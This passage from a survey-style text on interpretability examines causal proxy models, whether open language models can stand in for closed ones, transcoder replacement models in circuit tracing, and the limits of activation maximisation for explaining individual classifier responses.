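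The main drawback of a causal proxy as an explanation is that it is as large as the classifier and no easier to read, so people have to test it on inputs instead of studying its weights. But it can predict how the classifier would respond to an edited review that nobody has written. Wu and colleagues also used GPT-3, a large language model, to write the edited review, then ran the real classifier on it. With human edits as examples in the prompt, this did nearly as well as the best causal proxy in most cases, and it avoids the errors a proxy can make in imitating the classifier.

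Wu and colleagues' other version of the causal proxy shows that a proxy can pass the test without revealing how the original classifier works. In this version, the signal for "food becomes negative" is a set of numbers copied from inside the proxy while it processes another review with bad food. For BERT, each aspect has its own block of 192 numbers in the tenth layer, so training pushes the proxy to store information about the food in the food block. In a sample review, Wu and colleagues traced which words affected the prediction through each block. They found "loud" for the noise block, and "friendly" and "waiter" for the service block, though also, wrongly, "delicious". The same places in the original classifier showed no such pattern. One review is weak evidence, but the result is expected because only the proxy was trained to have this arrangement.

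Wu and colleagues point out that the proxy rates reviews about as accurately as the classifier and predicts changes in its own outputs even better than changes in the classifier's. They suggest replacing the classifier with the proxy. The explanation would then describe the system that made the decision, which removes the worry about substitution, but only for decisions made after the switch.

### When one language model stands in for another

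Researchers can't copy a classifier's weights when a company keeps them secret, so they often study an open language model instead and hope that their findings carry over to a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models to measure how far such findings carry over.

The experiment used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. For each question, the researchers calculated each model's log-odds, which is the logarithm of its probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no". Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds across all the questions. To measure causal effects, the researchers removed one segment of the prompt at a time, such as a sentence, for a total of 27,516 segments. A segment's attribution is the change in log-odds when it is removed, and attribution fidelity is the r² between two models' attributions.

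Both measures ignore scale. If deleting a sentence always had twice as much effect on the closed model as on the open one, attribution fidelity would still be a perfect 1. A high score therefore means that one model's attributions could be used to predict the other's after rescaling.

Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in every pair of models, but much of the gap comes from agreement on the right answers, as with Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o. For example, if two models each give log-odds of about +4 when the right answer is "yes" and −4 when it is "no", plus unrelated random variation of around 1, their r² is 0.89 over all questions but 0 among questions with the same right answer. This agreement doesn't raise attribution fidelity, because subtracting two outputs for the same question cancels whatever the model adds for the right answer.

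When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer, the gap shrank, and for one group it disappeared:

| Questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

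The reversal in the last two rows comes partly from selection. Keeping only the questions that both models got right narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers the correlation even if the models are no less alike. So the study doesn't establish that models generally agree more about answers than about reasons.

The attribution figure is a firmer result. The median r² of 0.451 is well above the 0.175 produced by shuffling the attributions, and well below the 0.913 or more that repeated measurements showed was possible despite random error. These models share some of their sensitivity to the text, but a researcher who used one to predict how deletions affect another would often be wrong. Attribution fidelity also depends on what is deleted. It fell to 0.168 when Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.719.

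Looking inside the models did not help much, because models with similar internals can still respond differently to the same change. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier parts of a text, and the weights it gives to those parts are a popular guide to what matters. Average attention weights agreed closely among the five open models whose internals Chlenski and colleagues examined (median r² of 0.904), but the weights in an open model predicted attributions in other models with a median r² of only 0.002. Deleting a segment also disturbed the open models' internal states by similar amounts (0.843), although the direction of the disturbance, towards "yes" or "no", was much less consistent across them (0.201).

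An open model can still be a useful guide in some cases. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single segment most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen had an 82% success rate at identifying the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. Choosing by word overlap had a 63% success rate, and chance would give 29%. On the remaining questions, Qwen's success rate was 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would identify the right sentence.

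These results are for tasks with a fixed set of answers. Chlenski and colleagues could not test the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers don't reveal the probabilities the measurements rely on. The closed models they did test, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are older than today's strongest, so these figures don't show how well an open model would stand in for a current closed one.

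### Replacement models in circuit tracing

A language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) is a classifier with tokens as its classes. In the Anthropic study *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built proxies for the computation inside such models. They trained a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers, which do much of its processing. The transcoder does this with features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people can often tell what a feature represents. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one.

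Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two proxies built from a transcoder. A full replacement model replaces all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's outputs. A local replacement model, built for one prompt, adds back the transcoder's errors to preserve the original outputs.

For an 18-layer model, the largest full replacement gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test hard by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The local replacement matches the original exactly on the prompt it was built for, but the added error terms guarantee this, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

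To get such evidence, they intervened on features inside the models. They used the local replacement to score how strongly one feature should influence another, then switched off the first feature and observed the second. The scores and the observed effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so explanations of this kind are more trustworthy for short chains of steps than for long ones.

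The remaining worry is that a transcoder may match a model's behaviour using a different algorithm. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives an example from a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. A transcoder could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's behaviour.

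The training objective in *Circuit Tracing* encourages such shortcuts. Its penalty depends on how many features are active and on the combined length of each feature's outputs. If an early feature writes to a second layer as strongly as to the first, its penalty rises by a factor of at most 1.41, while activating another feature of the same strength would double the total. The transcoder can therefore incur a smaller penalty by having the early feature supply a later result directly than by representing the step in between.

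A replacement model that leaves out a step may still correctly show which words in the prompt led to the next token. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the original model computed an intermediate result or went straight to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues add that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a fundamentally different function from the original's, and could then be badly wrong on unusual inputs.

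## How activation maximisation works

In its original form, activation maximisation runs the classifier itself and adjusts an input until the output is high. It uses no second model, so it avoids the risk that a proxy may work differently from the classifier it imitates. Many later versions use a second model to generate the images, which raises a new doubt about what those images show.

### The objective and the search

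The aim is to find the input x that maximises

score(x) − λ × R(x)

Here score(x) is the classifier's score for the chosen class, R(x) is the regulariser, which is large for inputs that look unnatural or extreme, and λ sets the regulariser's weight. To visualise a unit in a middle layer, researchers replace the class score with that unit's activity.

There are far too many possible images to try them all, so most versions use gradient ascent:

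1. Choose a starting image, such as random noise or plain grey.
2. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Change every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the objective.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the score passes a chosen threshold or the search has taken a fixed number of steps.

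The update in the third step is

new x = x + step size × (gradient of score − λ × gradient of R)

Activation maximisation uses almost the same calculation as training a network, but it adjusts the image instead of the weights, which stay fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps for each image. Because the search uses only the effects of small changes, it can stop at a local maximum, an input that scores higher than all nearby inputs but lower than some input further away.

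### The class score or the probability

A class's probability can rise just because another class's score falls, so a search for a high probability of "dog" might produce an image that is merely unlike a cat. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore maximised the score before the softmax. They also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were less clear.

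The score has a drawback too. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image with a high score for "hartebeest" is likely to have a high score for "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike. It may not show what is distinctive about either class. They prefer the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is

gradient of log p(k) = gradient of score k − sum over j of p(j) × gradient of score j

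The gradient of the probability p(k) is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by p(k). If a search starts from an image to which the classifier gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.001, the first steps are about a thousand times smaller than they would be if the search maximised the log probability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that maximising the probability may have worked badly because of numerical problems like this, rather than because of the influence of the other classes.

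Maximising the score is better for finding what counts as evidence for a hartebeest, while maximising the logarithm of the probability is better for finding what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala.

### Why an unrestricted search returns noise

Without a regulariser, the search usually produces an image that looks like television static. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that direct gradient ascent quickly found unrecognisable images to which the classifier assigned probabilities above 99.99%.

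Activation maximisation can produce speckle instead of a recognisable object, largely because images have so many pixels. CaffeNet, an image classifier used in much of this research, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose changing any one of these numbers by an amount too small to see raises the class score by 0.0001. If the effects add up, changing all of them raises the score by more than 15, which multiplies the odds of the class by over three million. The changes form speckle because neighbouring pixels don't have to change in the same direction. Drawing a real object would require thousands of pixels to change together, which the objective doesn't reward. Zhu and Cangelosi add that the gradients of trained networks often favour fine, rapidly alternating patterns, which are weak in natural photographs.

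The static is a correct result of the search because the classifier gives it a high score, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know which recognisable things the class output responds to.

### From penalties to text prompts

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues used the search on the hidden units of networks trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a classifier with 1,000 object classes. They started from the average training image and used the sum of the squared pixel values as a regulariser, which discourages extreme colours. Their pictures showed several aspects of an object at once but were still far from natural.

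Yosinski, Clune and colleagues introduced more regularisers in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) because earlier images were hard to recognise. They blurred the image during the search to remove fine patterns, and set pixels to zero if their values or gradients were small, as described in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Other researchers penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. These regularisers make small patches look more natural but don't control the whole picture, so a search for "bell pepper" might return pieces of several peppers scattered across the image.

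*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) made a bigger change by searching over the input to a generator instead of over pixels. The generator is a second network, trained on photographs to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. At each step, the generator produces an image from the code, the classifier scores it, and the gradient passes back through both networks to determine how the code should change. The search can return only images the generator can produce, and these look almost real.

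In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues searched for images without using a generator. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, from broad ones that change slowly to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. They searched over combinations of these waves and gave the broad ones more weight. During the search, they also randomly shifted, rotated or resized the image so that a high score could not depend on the exact position of each pixel.

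According to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023), this approach fails on larger, more recent networks because fine waves still come to dominate. Each wave has a magnitude, or strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. The paper's method, MACO, sets each wave's magnitude to its average in real photographs and searches only over the phases, so the search can move fine detail around but can't add more of it.

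Fel and colleagues showed images made for ResNetV2 to six other classifiers. The other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82 to 97% of MACO's images and 20 to 64% of those made by the earlier wave method. This is good evidence that MACO's images resemble their classes, but weaker evidence that they reveal how ResNetV2 differs from other classifiers, because a feature that only ResNetV2 responds to would tend to lower these percentages. Fel and colleagues accept that showing such features may require less natural-looking images.

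*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. The gradient passes back through all three models to a set of numbers placed in front of the sentence. These numbers steer BERT's choice of words, while BERT itself stays fixed. The gradient was too weak to work alone, so DEXTER also adjusts the numbers to make BERT repeat the words that have done best so far. The search produces a readable prompt as well as a picture. To report on a classifier's biases, DEXTER makes 50 such images, and a language model captions them and summarises the captions.

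In one example, Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER to make images for the five internal features that mattered most to a classifier's "dog sled" output. None of the images included a sled. A dataset had already labelled all five features as incidental to the class, so the images illustrated a known fault in the classifier.

### Several maximising inputs for one class

The result can depend heavily on the search. The two-route classifier, for example, outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1, so every photograph with a perfectly clear hull is a global maximum, whatever its sail looks like.

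Suppose the search starts at (0.5, 0.1) with a step size of 0.1. The hull determines the probability, so the gradient is 1 for the hull and 0 for the sail. Each step adds 0.1 to x1, and the search reaches (1, 0.1) after five steps. If the search starts at input A, (0.1, 0.8), the sail determines the probability, so the gradient is 0 for the hull and 0.9 for the sail. The search stops after three steps at (0.1, 1), where the probability is 0.9. This is a local maximum, because small changes to x1 have no effect there and the probability would rise only after x1 passed 0.9.

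A penalty of λ × (x1² + x2²) removes whatever the classifier doesn't need:

| Start | Penalty | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1) | None | (1, 0.1) | 1 |
| Input A | None | (0.1, 1) | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | λ = 0.1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Input A | λ = 0.1 | (0, 1) | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | λ = 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

With the small penalty, (1, 0) is the only global maximum of the objective, but the search from A still ends at a sail with no hull. A different penalty can change the global maximum. If a clear hull cost 0.2 and a sail cost nothing, (0, 1) would score 0.9, while every photograph with a clear hull would score 0.8.

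Strong regularisers also produce inputs that don't come close to maximising the output, as the last row shows. Fel and colleagues measured this on the FlexiViT network, where MACO's images had an average class score of about 5. Removing the random cropping raised the average to about 8, and removing the random noise as well raised it to nearly 12, but the images looked less like their classes.

The starting point may matter less for image networks than it does here. Nguyen and colleagues say in their survey that searches from different random images often converge on similar results. Even then, the unit may respond to more than one thing. They mention a unit in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces, and searches that only produced human faces would miss the lions. One remedy is to sort the training photographs into groups and start a separate search from the average of each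 group.

### Which part of the picture comes from the classifier?

Nguyen and colleagues' survey also gives a formula that makes the regulariser's share explicit. If the regulariser expresses how probable an image is in the first place, the search maximises

log p(class | x) + log p(x)

The first term comes from the classifier and the second from the regulariser or generator. Where changing the input doesn't change the first term, the second term alone determines that part of the resulting input.

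Suppose a generator learned from photographs in which the hull and the sail were always equally clear, so it can draw only images with x1 = x2. The search with the two-route classifier then returns (1, 1), a boat with a clear hull and a clear sail. The hull alone is enough for a probability of 1, so removing the sail would not change the classifier's output. The sail appears only because the generator cannot draw a clear hull without it, but a viewer would naturally assume that the sail raised the classifier's probability.

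The same doubt applies to real pictures. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) argue that if an image made for the "lawn mower" output contains grass, we can be more confident that the output responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs might add grass simply because lawn mowers usually stand on it. Their images also contained complete, well-formed objects, from which they concluded that the classifier had learned the overall structure of objects. Earlier methods, which produced scattered fragments, had suggested the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues report evidence that the structure did not come from the generator, but the disagreement shows how easily changing the regulariser can alter the apparent answer.

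Nguyen and colleagues' generator also favoured CaffeNet. It had learned to rebuild photographs from that network's internal features, and its pictures were best for CaffeNet and tended to get worse for less similar networks. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, although they found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate a generator's contribution from the classifier's. MACO's constraint is at least simple enough to state exactly, since it fixes only the strength of each wave.

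Carnemolla and colleagues compared images generated from DEXTER's prompts with images generated from the class name alone. They generated 100 of each for 30 classes and counted how many activated the class. In the 15 classes with features that dataset annotators considered central to the object, DEXTER averaged 88 and the class name 86. For these classes, Stable Diffusion's usual images already activate the class most of the time, and DEXTER's search adds almost nothing. In the 15 classes with incidental features, such as backgrounds, DEXTER averaged 63 and the class name 43. This larger gap is better evidence that the search found something about the classifier, though the results varied widely between classes.

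### Comparison with a reference autoencoder

Schneider and Vlachos (2020) faced a similar problem with a different method in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*. To show what information a classifier keeps about a photograph, they train a second network, called a decoder, to reconstruct the photograph from the activity of one of the classifier's layers. If the reconstruction is blurred, the classifier may have discarded the detail, or the decoder may reconstruct it poorly.

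Their remedy is to train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, every part of which learns only to reproduce photographs. A viewer compares the original photograph with both reconstructions and attributes to the classifier only changes that the reference doesn't also make. With pictures of handbags, for example, both reconstructions lost the texture, so this loss is not evidence about the classifier. Only the reconstruction from the classifier made the shades of grey more uniform, which suggests that the classifier doesn't need the exact shades.

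The comparison is useful, but it doesn't isolate what a classifier has learned. Schneider and Vlachos also tried it on a classifier with random weights. Reconstructions from the last convolutional layer had an error 2.1 points above the reference's for the random classifier and 2.7 points above it for the trained one. So a large gap can appear before a classifier has learned anything, because no one trained it to preserve images.

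*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) lists activation maximisation with a generator among the methods that do not account for such distortions. Schneider and Vlachos had suggested earlier that their idea might help with activation maximisation too. It can't carry over directly, because activation maximisation has no original photograph to rebuild. The nearest equivalent is to keep the generator and search settings fixed, change the classifier, and see how the picture changes.

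In a test described in their survey, Nguyen and colleagues trained a copy of CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the generator then produced images with the swapped colours. Since the generator had learned from ordinary photographs, the odd colours must have come from the classifier.

The test is much less informative when the picture doesn't change. With the generator that always draws hull and sail together, the search also produces (1, 1) for a classifier that responds only to sails. The two pictures are identical even though the classifiers respond to different features, so the comparison can't show that either feature matters. Similarly, if a reference search also drew grass around the lawn mower, the lawn mower output might still respond to grass.

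When Carnemolla and colleagues started a DEXTER search for "tiger" with the misleading word "lion", it still found features relevant to tigers, which suggests that the search can recover from a poor starting word. Adding the main feature from a written report to the image prompt also increased the activation of the class, which shows that the language model did not simply invent the reports. However, Stable Diffusion may draw other things along with the added feature, so neither check establishes which part of the picture raised the score.

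### What a maximising input establishes

Anyone can run a maximising input through the classifier, however the input was produced, and confirm that it gets a high score. If the picture lacks something the class seems to require, the classifier can produce a high score without it. If the picture contains something unexpected, removing it and running the classifier again will show whether it affected that score. Both findings are facts about the classifier itself, but they don't yet explain its response to any other picture.

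A captioning network chooses each word according to its probability, so it works as a classifier with words as its classes. Nguyen and colleagues showed how useful activation maximisation can be by searching for images that would make such a network produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches and trees, but no birds.

They then tested the captioner on a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which it described correctly. When they edited out the bird and left the branch, the caption still included a bird. The generator can't have caused this error, since it had no part in making the photograph. They concluded that the captioner had learned a strong association between birds and branches, though they could not tell whether the fault was in the part that processes images or the part that produces language.

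## Why a maximising input does not explain another response

Nguyen and colleagues had to edit one photograph and run their captioner again to find out how it handled that photograph. The images they had generated couldn't have shown this, because the search that produced them had never used the photograph.

### The argument from the missing input

The same difficulty arises whenever someone uses activation maximisation to explain a single response. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

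1. The standard search uses the classifier, the chosen class and a regulariser, but never the input whose response someone wants to explain.
2. It therefore gives the same picture for every input in the class.
3. Inputs in the same class can get their responses from different features.
4. So the picture can't show which feature produced the response to this input.

With a small penalty on unneeded features, the best possible input for the two-route classifier is (1, 0), a perfectly clear hull with no sail. Compare input A with a photograph that has a fairly clear hull and almost no sail:

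| | Input A: (0.1, 0.8) | Second photograph: (0.72, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising input for the class | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Response | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Response with x1 removed | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Response with x2 removed | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The two photographs get the same response and have the same maximising input, a picture of a hull, but the sail produced the response to photograph A and the hull produced the response to the second photograph. Someone who uses that picture to explain both responses will be right about the second photograph and wrong about A, and cannot tell from the picture which explanation is correct.

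A better search would not help, because the picture of a hull already correctly shows what maximises the class probability, and a more realistic hull would be just as misleading about A. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the faults of particular regularisers and generators.

Researchers who work on maximising inputs accept that these do not explain the response to another input. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) says that a standard visualisation gives one global explanation per feature, which does not explain why the feature is active for a particular image. It adds that people use attribution far more in practice, because they usually want to know about a specific image, such as one that the classifier got wrong. A maximising input is about the right classifier, but it is not about the particular input whose response needs explaining, which causal grounding also requires.

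In some classifiers, every response comes from the same feature. If the classifier were p = x1, the hull would produce every response, and the picture of a hull would correctly explain all of them. But the search returns (1, 0) for that classifier too, so a reader would have to know already that only the hull can produce a response before trusting the picture to explain each one.

### How much the extremes reveal about a function

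Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked how much a user can predict about a function from its highest and lowest points. In their theory, an input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the output is also between 0 and 1. The user knows which inputs give the lowest and highest outputs, and what those outputs are. In practice, users often know less, since a real search may find only a local maximum, and many published visualisations leave out the minimising input.

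The user can then apply any rule to these four facts to predict the outputs for other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues consider three standards of success, from strictest to weakest: predicting the output exactly, predicting it within a chosen error, and telling whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest output. All three matter for causal explanation, because a photograph with its sail removed is another input, and someone who can't predict the output for that input doesn't know what the sail contributed.

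One simple rule works to a limited extent for every function. If the user always predicts the value halfway between the lowest and highest outputs, the error is never more than

(highest output − lowest output) / 2

For the two-route classifier, the rule predicts 0.5 for every photograph, which is wrong by 0.22 at A and by 0.10 at B. The rule doesn't use any information about what the maximising input looks like.

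Theorem 1 shows that, for many kinds of function, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the distance between the lowest and highest outputs. For any rule and any function of the given kind, another function of that kind has the same four facts, and the rule's largest error on it is at least this big. Theorem 2 gives a similar result for the weakest standard. Unless the function is constant, another function has the same four facts, and the rule places some of its outputs on the wrong side of the halfway value.

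This is because the rule must make the same predictions for every function that shares the four facts. For example, x^0.1 and x^10 both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first gives 0.933 and the second gives 0.001. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.433 for the first and 0.499 for the second, and moving it closer to one value moves it further from the other. The output is closer to the maximum for the first function and closer to the minimum for the second, so the rule cannot get even that comparison right for both.

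### Which kinds of function the extremes determine

Geirhos and colleagues examined whether knowing more about the classifier would help, under assumptions ranging from none to very strong. Their answers are the same for exact and approximate prediction, so the table combines the two.

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user reliably predict the output? | Can the user reliably tell whether it is closer to the highest or lowest? |
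|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error on examples | No | No |
| Its output can't change faster than a known limit (Lipschitz) | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of flat pieces joined together (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
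| It is a weighted sum of several features plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is a weighted "sum" of a single feature plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The two-route classifier and p = x1 are both piecewise affine, monotonic and convex. Suppose a user knows that the classifier has these properties, and that its output has a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0). Both functions fit this information, but at A one gives 0.72 and the other gives 0.10, so the user can't tell whether the response is above or below 0.5.

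The result for weighted sums is perhaps the most surprising, because a weighted sum is about the simplest model there is. Consider

p = 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2  and  p = 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2

Both classifiers give their lowest probability at (0, 0) and their highest at (1, 1), so the maximising input for both is a boat with a clear hull and a clear sail. But the hull matters nine times as much as the sail in the first classifier, and the sail matters nine times as much as the hull in the second. At A they give 0.17 and 0.73. The picture of the boat shows that both features raise the probability, but not how much each one matters. With a single feature the problem disappears, because two points determine a straight line.

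A limit on how fast the output can change helps because inputs close to the maximising input must then also produce high outputs. But changes too small for people to see can have large effects on the output of many image classifiers, so the limit for those classifiers would probably be too loose to be useful.

These are worst-case results, and "No" in the table means only that there is no guarantee. Each rule fails for some function, and the large error in Theorem 1 need occur at only one input. A classifier trained on photographs may be much better behaved than x^10. People also use knowledge beyond the four facts, such as what boats look like.

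The theorems rule out the claim that extreme examples alone are enough for understanding a black box. This limit isn't specific to activation maximisation, because without some assumption about the function, its outputs on a thousand photographs wouldn't determine its output on another one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to build networks with more restricted structures if they want guarantees.

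### Do maximising images and photographs take the same path?

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unaltered copy of GoogLeNet (Inception-V1). They reasoned that if a picture made to maximise the "cat" output shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. If it gets its high score through different units, it is a poor guide to how the network processes the photographs.

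They made visualisations for the class outputs using the method from *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they recorded every unit's activity and compared pairs of images by Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether the units that are most active for one image are also the most active for the other. They then rescaled the correlations so that 1 meant a visualisation was as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs were to each other. A score of 0 meant it was only as similar to them as photographs of different classes were to each other.

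The similarity score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers. In those layers, a visualisation for cats resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. The similarity rose in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same results.

Some difference in processing is expected because a synthetic image may have unusual colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for the earliest layers. But the middle layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, and they argue that a picture meant to explain how the network recognises cats should activate those layers much as a photo of a cat does. They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

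That conclusion may be a little too strong. Photographs of the same class often share backgrounds, such as sky behind aeroplanes, which raises their similarity even if the background has no effect on the classification. A visualisation without the sky would score lower for a reason unrelated to how the network recognises aeroplanes. The check also covered only one network and one way of making the images. Geirhos and colleagues present it as a test that a good method has to pass, and they point out that passing would not prove a method reliable. The higher similarity in the later layers also doesn't establish that activity arrived there by the same path.

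The result still weakens the more modest claim that a maximising image shows how the class's photographs typically get their responses. For these visualisations, the early and middle layers provide no support for that claim. Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations almost at will while leaving its accuracy nearly unchanged, so an auditor can't rely on visualisations of a network that somebody else controls.

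### Can people use the pictures to make predictions?

The theorems allow any rule for making predictions, but the pictures are meant for people. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can use the pictures to predict which photographs a channel inside GoogLeNet responds to. Participants saw a set of reference images for the channel and then had to choose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The other photograph hardly activated it at all. Guessing would be right half the time.

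In the first experiment, ten participants were 82% accurate when the reference images came from activation maximisation and close to chance without reference images, so the generated images do contain useful information. The researchers had intended real photographs that strongly activated the channel only as a simple baseline, but with these as reference images, accuracy was 92% and participants gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

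A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave similar results. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph. Experts on neural networks did no better than other people. In the first experiment, choosing channels whose visualisations looked easy to interpret had made little difference.

This task tests whether people can tell what kind of image strongly activates a channel, but not whether they know what in a given image caused its response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test closer to the causal question. If a picture shows what causes a unit to respond, people who have seen it should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the unit's response.

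For each trial, the researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. They had tried every position for the square and chosen the two that left the channel most and least active. Participants had to say which copy activated it more. There were 18 channels, drawn from nine layers, and five groups of 50 online participants. Each group saw different reference images:

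| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine images from activation maximisation | about 68% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66 to 67% |

People scored seven or eight percentage points higher with the synthetic images than with no pictures, but not significantly higher than with the alternatives. Participants could have worked out many of their correct answers from common sense. Always picking the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%, and so would always picking the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better.

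The benefit of the synthetic images over no pictures was about eight points, down from about 30 in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. This suggests that people learn more from them about which images activate a channel most than about which part of an image it responds to. However, the tasks differ in difficulty. The squares all had the same size and shape, so even the best position might not have covered the important part neatly. Participants also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects.

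Later work has repeated both kinds of test on more networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine models, in a version of the task with two different photographs. Real photographs helped people more than maximising images did for every model where the researchers compared them. One of these models had been trained to resist tiny misleading changes to images, and other researchers had expected such training to produce clearer visualisations. Accuracy with photographs was around 80%, but it fell sharply when people had to choose between images that activated the unit less extremely. Extreme examples are therefore a weak guide to ordinary cases, as one would expect from the theorems.

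The occlusion test has produced better results for newer kinds of image. Fel and colleagues ran it with 174 participants, using the class outputs of three networks instead of channels inside one. The older visualisations gave no significant advantage over having no pictures. But with images made by Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, the odds of a correct answer were 2 to 2.5 times those in the group without pictures.

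This is the best evidence that maximising inputs can help people predict the effects of interventions, but it is unclear how the images helped. The outputs stood for familiar things, such as peacocks and broccoli, so a participant who recognised a peacock in the images could choose the copy in which the peacock was still visible without having learned anything about this network. No group saw only the class name, so the study can't separate this effect from real insight into the classifier. In a pilot study with squares placed as in the 2021 experiment, people using common sense without any explanatory images were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues then moved the squares to make the task harder.

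Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, ran a similar test with 42 participants on four class outputs and nine inner units of ResNet50. Their method adjusts an image until the distribution of activity it produces inside the network matches that for a set of real photographs, rather than maximising anything. With these images, participants were right 100% of the time on class outputs and 95% on inner units, compared with 93% and 89% for MACO and 90% and 87% for the older visualisations. They report no group without pictures, so we can't tell how much of this success came from the images. The questions may simply have been easy, since even the lowest score was 87%.

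### Replies that keep the standard search

One reply accepts the argument but denies that anyone should use a maximising input to explain a single response. On this view, its purpose is to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this approach, and write on their conference poster that visualisations are best for exploration and generating hypotheses.

*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes a model that predicts activity in the human visual cortex from the internal activity of an image classifier. The researchers searched for images that would maximise the predicted activity of chosen brain regions, then tested the predictions by showing those images to people in a scanner. The images reliably increased activity in the targeted regions. This result doesn't explain why a region responded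 to some other picture, but the researchers weren't trying to explain that.

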